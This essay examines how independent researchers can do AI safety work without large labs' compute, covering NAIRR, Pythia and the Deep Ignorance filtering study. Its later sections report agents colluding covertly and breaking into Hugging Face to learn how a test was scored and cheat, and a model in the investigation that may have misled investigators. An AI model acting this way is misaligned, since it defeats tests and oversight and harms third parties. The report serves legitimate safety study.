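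American programmes were at an earlier stage when Marketplace surveyed them in October 2025. California had just launched CalCompute to look into building a public GPU cluster for start-ups and non-profit researchers. New York and the federal government each had a pilot programme. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models together with their training data, was working with the federal pilot, NAIRR. Hanna Hajishirzi, a University of Washington professor who works with the institute, wanted access to extend well beyond a few universities and non-profits.

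The researchers such programmes are meant to help had mixed feelings about them. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, respondents chose grants (325), computing power (268), data (238) and technical staff (148). Some feared that public machines would soon be obsolete, or hard to use without expert help. One wanted taxes to pay for "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware". Gelles and colleagues added that free compute might go mainly to those who already use a lot of it, widening the differences among academics.

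The NAIRR proposals that Besiroglu and colleagues discuss came to $2.25 billion. If a training run cost $30 million, that would pay for 75 models like Claude Sonnet 3.7, though nobody proposed spending it that way. They would give priority to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety, security and understanding how large models work. Biderman's request to the Senate was broader, for open research in general. If public compute stays scarce, the narrower policy looks better to me, because a few hundred GPUs divided among every field of AI would leave each with very little.

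Most federal supercomputers are poorly suited to the newest AI work, and Hajishirzi thought the government would probably have to subsidise commercial providers as well as build its own machines. Even with public funding, researchers might still run their experiments on technology companies' chips, but the companies would be paid and would have less say over who used them.

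## What independent safety researchers can do without a large laboratory's compute

Biderman also wants outsiders to have compute for the sake of safety. She made part of this argument to the senators and part to Marketplace, and together the parts come to this:

1. Nobody can answer certain safety questions about a model without its weights, its training data or control over its training.
2. The companies that build the leading models keep these to themselves, and they may not publish findings that could hurt them.
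3. Outsiders therefore need the means to build models of their own and study them.

Biderman gave the Senate forum examples of questions that nobody can answer without knowing what text a model was trained on. One is whether a model can infer scientific facts that its training text never states. If it can, deleting dangerous passages from that text won't prevent it from producing the information they contained.

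To support the second premise, she compared AI companies with tobacco companies and with fossil-fuel companies on climate change. "Maybe they know these things, maybe they don't," she told Marketplace, but they don't share them. This is an argument about incentives, and the report quotes no example of an AI company burying a finding. She told the senators more bluntly that companies censor such research and regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits.

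The second premise needs qualifying in 2026. Four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave their most capable internal models and much unpublished information to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's resulting May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. So companies do share some embarrassing facts, though they choose which ones. The conclusion also needs another step, because a law or contract could let outsiders study the companies' own models instead.

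In an early defense of its plan to release a copy of GPT-3, EleutherAI wrote that some important safety research needs large pretrained models, and that it wanted to make such research easy for people with few resources. However, the group would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it was capable of. This limit was sensible, but it restricts outside researchers to models that people already believe are fairly harmless.

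### What each kind of access costs

A researcher with API access can send text to a model and study the answers, which can be very cheap. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a 2022 proposal by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, estimated the cost of a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. The study probably used at most 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, which came to $24 at OpenAI's prices.

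Downloaded weights also let a researcher examine a model's internals and change them. For *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study of removing dangerous biology from training text, EleutherAI and its partners trained the finished models further to try to restore the missing knowledge. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs. Training one of the models from scratch took five days on 128 H100s, but the team had to do this to control what the model learned from.

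| Access | Example | Compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Testing GPT-3 for bias | 400,000 tokens | $24 |
| Downloaded weights | Trying to restore deleted knowledge | 34 GPU-hours | $100 |
| Training from scratch | One *Deep Ignorance* model | 15,632 GPU-hours | $47,000 |

The last two costs are based on a GPU rental price of $3 an hour. The whole project cost much more than one model. A $476,000 contract, about a sixth of EleutherAI's annual budget, covered all the pretraining runs.

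Working with downloaded weights is cheap here because the model has only 6.9 billion parameters. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running DeepSeek v3, one of the best open-weight models of early 2025, on one's own machines required eight H200s, at about $256,000 before the cost of servers. Fully fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or at least 41 H100s, which would cost about $1 million to buy. Renting hardware for a short experiment is far cheaper.

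### Pythia

EleutherAI built Pythia so that other people could study training without paying for it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed, and published 154 checkpoints per model. All models trained on the same version of the Pile were given the same text in the same order. An outsider can therefore see exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint, and compare the model with a larger one at the same point in training.

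One set of eight models took 136,070 GPU-hours, more than half of them for the largest model. The team trained two sets, then retrained both to fix small inconsistencies, using 544,280 GPU-hours in total on GPUs from Stability AI. That is about twice the GPU-hours CoreWeave gave for GPT-NeoX-20B.

The fixed order let the team test whether models memorise more of the text that comes late in training, as several members expected. Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private. The team gave the models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread evenly through training, so a developer can't protect private text by moving it to the beginning. Biderman and colleagues still recommend putting it there, because the developer then has longer to notice the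 problem before the run ends.

Checkpoints also let researchers run some training experiments with much less compute. To study gender bias, the team went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and retrained the model from there. This reduced stereotyping on the tests they used. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, repeating the last 7% of training takes about 2,300 GPU-hours, which a university could plausibly manage, compared with 33,500 for the full run.

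### Removing knowledge before training

Developers usually try to make a model safe after pretraining, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by suppressing dangerous knowledge. Anyone with the weights can generally undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI wrote with the UK AI Security Institute and a group at Oxford, tested whether keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data would prevent a model from learning it later.

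The team used a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. A milder filter passed them to a small language model, which classified whether they were really about the dangerous topics. Even the version that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute for training. The team then trained models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

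The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models assessed each possible answer separately, the unfiltered model got 36% right and the strictly filtered model got 24%, about the same as guessing. When they were given all the options together, they scored 43% and 35%. Average scores on general tests hardly changed.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, over ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand. The researchers cautioned that someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more, so the real obstacle for an attacker may be finding good text to train on.

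The study had other weaknesses. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined such prompts with further training. The models were not trained as chatbots and performed worse than other open models of their size, partly because the team stopped at a modest score on the biology test to save compute for more filtering experiments. The study also covered only one subject and used only multiple-choice tests.

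It nevertheless supports Biderman's argument quite well. Some large developers had said that they filter their training data too, but the researchers found none that said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. They also tried adding false biology to the training text. Anthropic had reported a successful proof of concept for this method, but here it gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Whatever the reason, outsiders could report the failure only because they had the compute to train the models.

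### When the company has the evidence

No amount of donated hardware would have let outsiders find out why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test, and had meant to keep them apart. Some agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

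Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, are open about how much they depended on the company. METR had already set out what such an investigation needs, and what they got falls well short of it:

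| What METR wants investigators to have | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Use of all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |

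OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It used this right to withhold some context about how it had trained the main model. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 a year earlier had also relied partly on the company's word. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said that OpenAI's answers to a checklist had increased its confidence in the results.

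The investigators did need compute. They used about $400,000 of free API credits, nearly as much as all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* cost, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were far too long for people to read. But GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. With their own GPUs, they could have had an open-weight model read the transcripts too, provided OpenAI let them make copies.

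A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, with a law requiring it if necessary. Biderman could fairly say that the episode proves her point about secrecy, though it doesn't prove that compute is the remedy.

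### Access to models instead of chips

In 2022, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the planned US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offer API access to large pretrained models alongside hardware and data. Under the proposal, researchers could use their computing allowance on these models, including ones that companies hosted, and the operators could watch for misuse.

They argued largely from cost. They estimated that training Gopher, a large language model DeepMind built in 2021, cost around $9 million. About the same sum could have given each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States five times the compute needed for a paper like the one on anti-Muslim bias. If the aim is to get as many people as possible examining large models, few uses of the money would do more.

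The authors conceded that open models usually give researchers more flexibility, but thought API access could become less restrictive. Companies could allow fine-tuning, or let outsiders analyse a model's inner workings remotely without handing over the weights. But neither Pythia nor *Deep Ignorance* could have run on such a service, because both depended on controlling the pretraining data. A company can also withdraw access when it dislikes the research, as Biderman told the senators.

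Anderljung and colleagues expected that persuading companies to take part would be especially difficult, and suggested paying the companies or appealing to their interest in public trust. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that a company will sometimes become more open after a serious incident, on its own terms. For anyone who wants to know what a particular commercial model does, the proposal is still more useful than extra GPUs, and it would leave compute funds for experiments on training.

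### Who releases the weights

Most outside researchers who need model weights download them from a company, so they depend on that company continuing to release them. MIT Technology Review (2023) reported that many open models at the time were built on Meta's LLaMA. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, said that if the risks grew, the company might release models only to known academic partners under confidentiality agreements.

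Biderman told the magazine that only a few organisations had pretrained such models and that she expected this to continue. She put the practical limit for most groups at 6 to 10 billion parameters, because connecting large numbers of GPUs is hard as well as expensive. The *Deep Ignorance* models were still within that range two years later.

The supply of weights has held up better than the article suggested it might. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners wrote that developers were releasing open-weight models at an increasing rate, and that these tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. In a law review article on AI openness, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) count DeepSeek's systems among those that rival American ones. Public institutions and universities have also produced large models, such as Apertus and Marin. Outsiders therefore depend much less on Meta than they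 did in 2023, although they now depend a good deal on the decisions of Chinese companies.

If every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, researchers would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but those would gradually become less useful for understanding new systems. Weights alone also don't satisfy Biderman's first premise. She told the senators that even companies that publish their models increasingly keep the details of training secret.

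### Which findings carry over to frontier models

The value of this work for safety depends on whether small open models resemble frontier models, the most capable of their time, in relevant ways. Biderman and colleagues found a reason for caution when they tested whether Pythia models multiply better with numbers that appear often in their training text. With four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in accuracy between the most and least common numbers was 13 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 66 points at 2.8 billion. A study of only the smaller model would have missed most of the effect.

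Findings about knowledge seem the most likely to carry over to larger models. Other researchers had found that filtering durably suppressed knowledge in models of up to 500 million parameters, and *Deep Ignorance* later reported a similar result in models about 14 times as large. Filtering's already small share of the total compute should shrink as models grow, because filtering a given amount of text takes roughly the same work whatever the model's size, while training compute grows with the number of parameters.

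But the filtered models readily used information that someone gave them, and a frontier agent can find information by searching the web. Filtering could therefore work just as well in a frontier model and still protect people less. The researchers reply that a person could do the same search without the model. That is true for simple facts, but it is a less convincing reply when the agent can also plan and carry out the work.

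Findings about behaviour look much less secure. In two other 2025 studies, filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. EleutherAI and its partners suspect that filtering can remove precise facts but not a general tendency, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. The Hugging Face attack mainly involved such tendencies, in agents that worked for days and cooperated in large numbers. A 6.9-billion-parameter model without chatbot training can't do anything similar.

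Outside researchers can still test possible explanations. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Outside researchers could train a capable open-weight model in the same way, give many copies of it impossible tasks and a way to communicate, and see whether they cheat together. This would require a lot of computing time but no pretraining. A positive result would make the explanation more plausible, though only OpenAI could confirm it for its own model.

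Filtering has yet to be tested on a series of models of increasing size, which *Deep Ignorance* recommended as future work. By the usual rule of thumb, training a filtered model as large as Apertus on as much text would take about 280 times the compute of one *Deep Ignorance* model. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $13 million, more than four times EleutherAI's annual budget, though Switzerland has already provided as much compute for Apertus itself.
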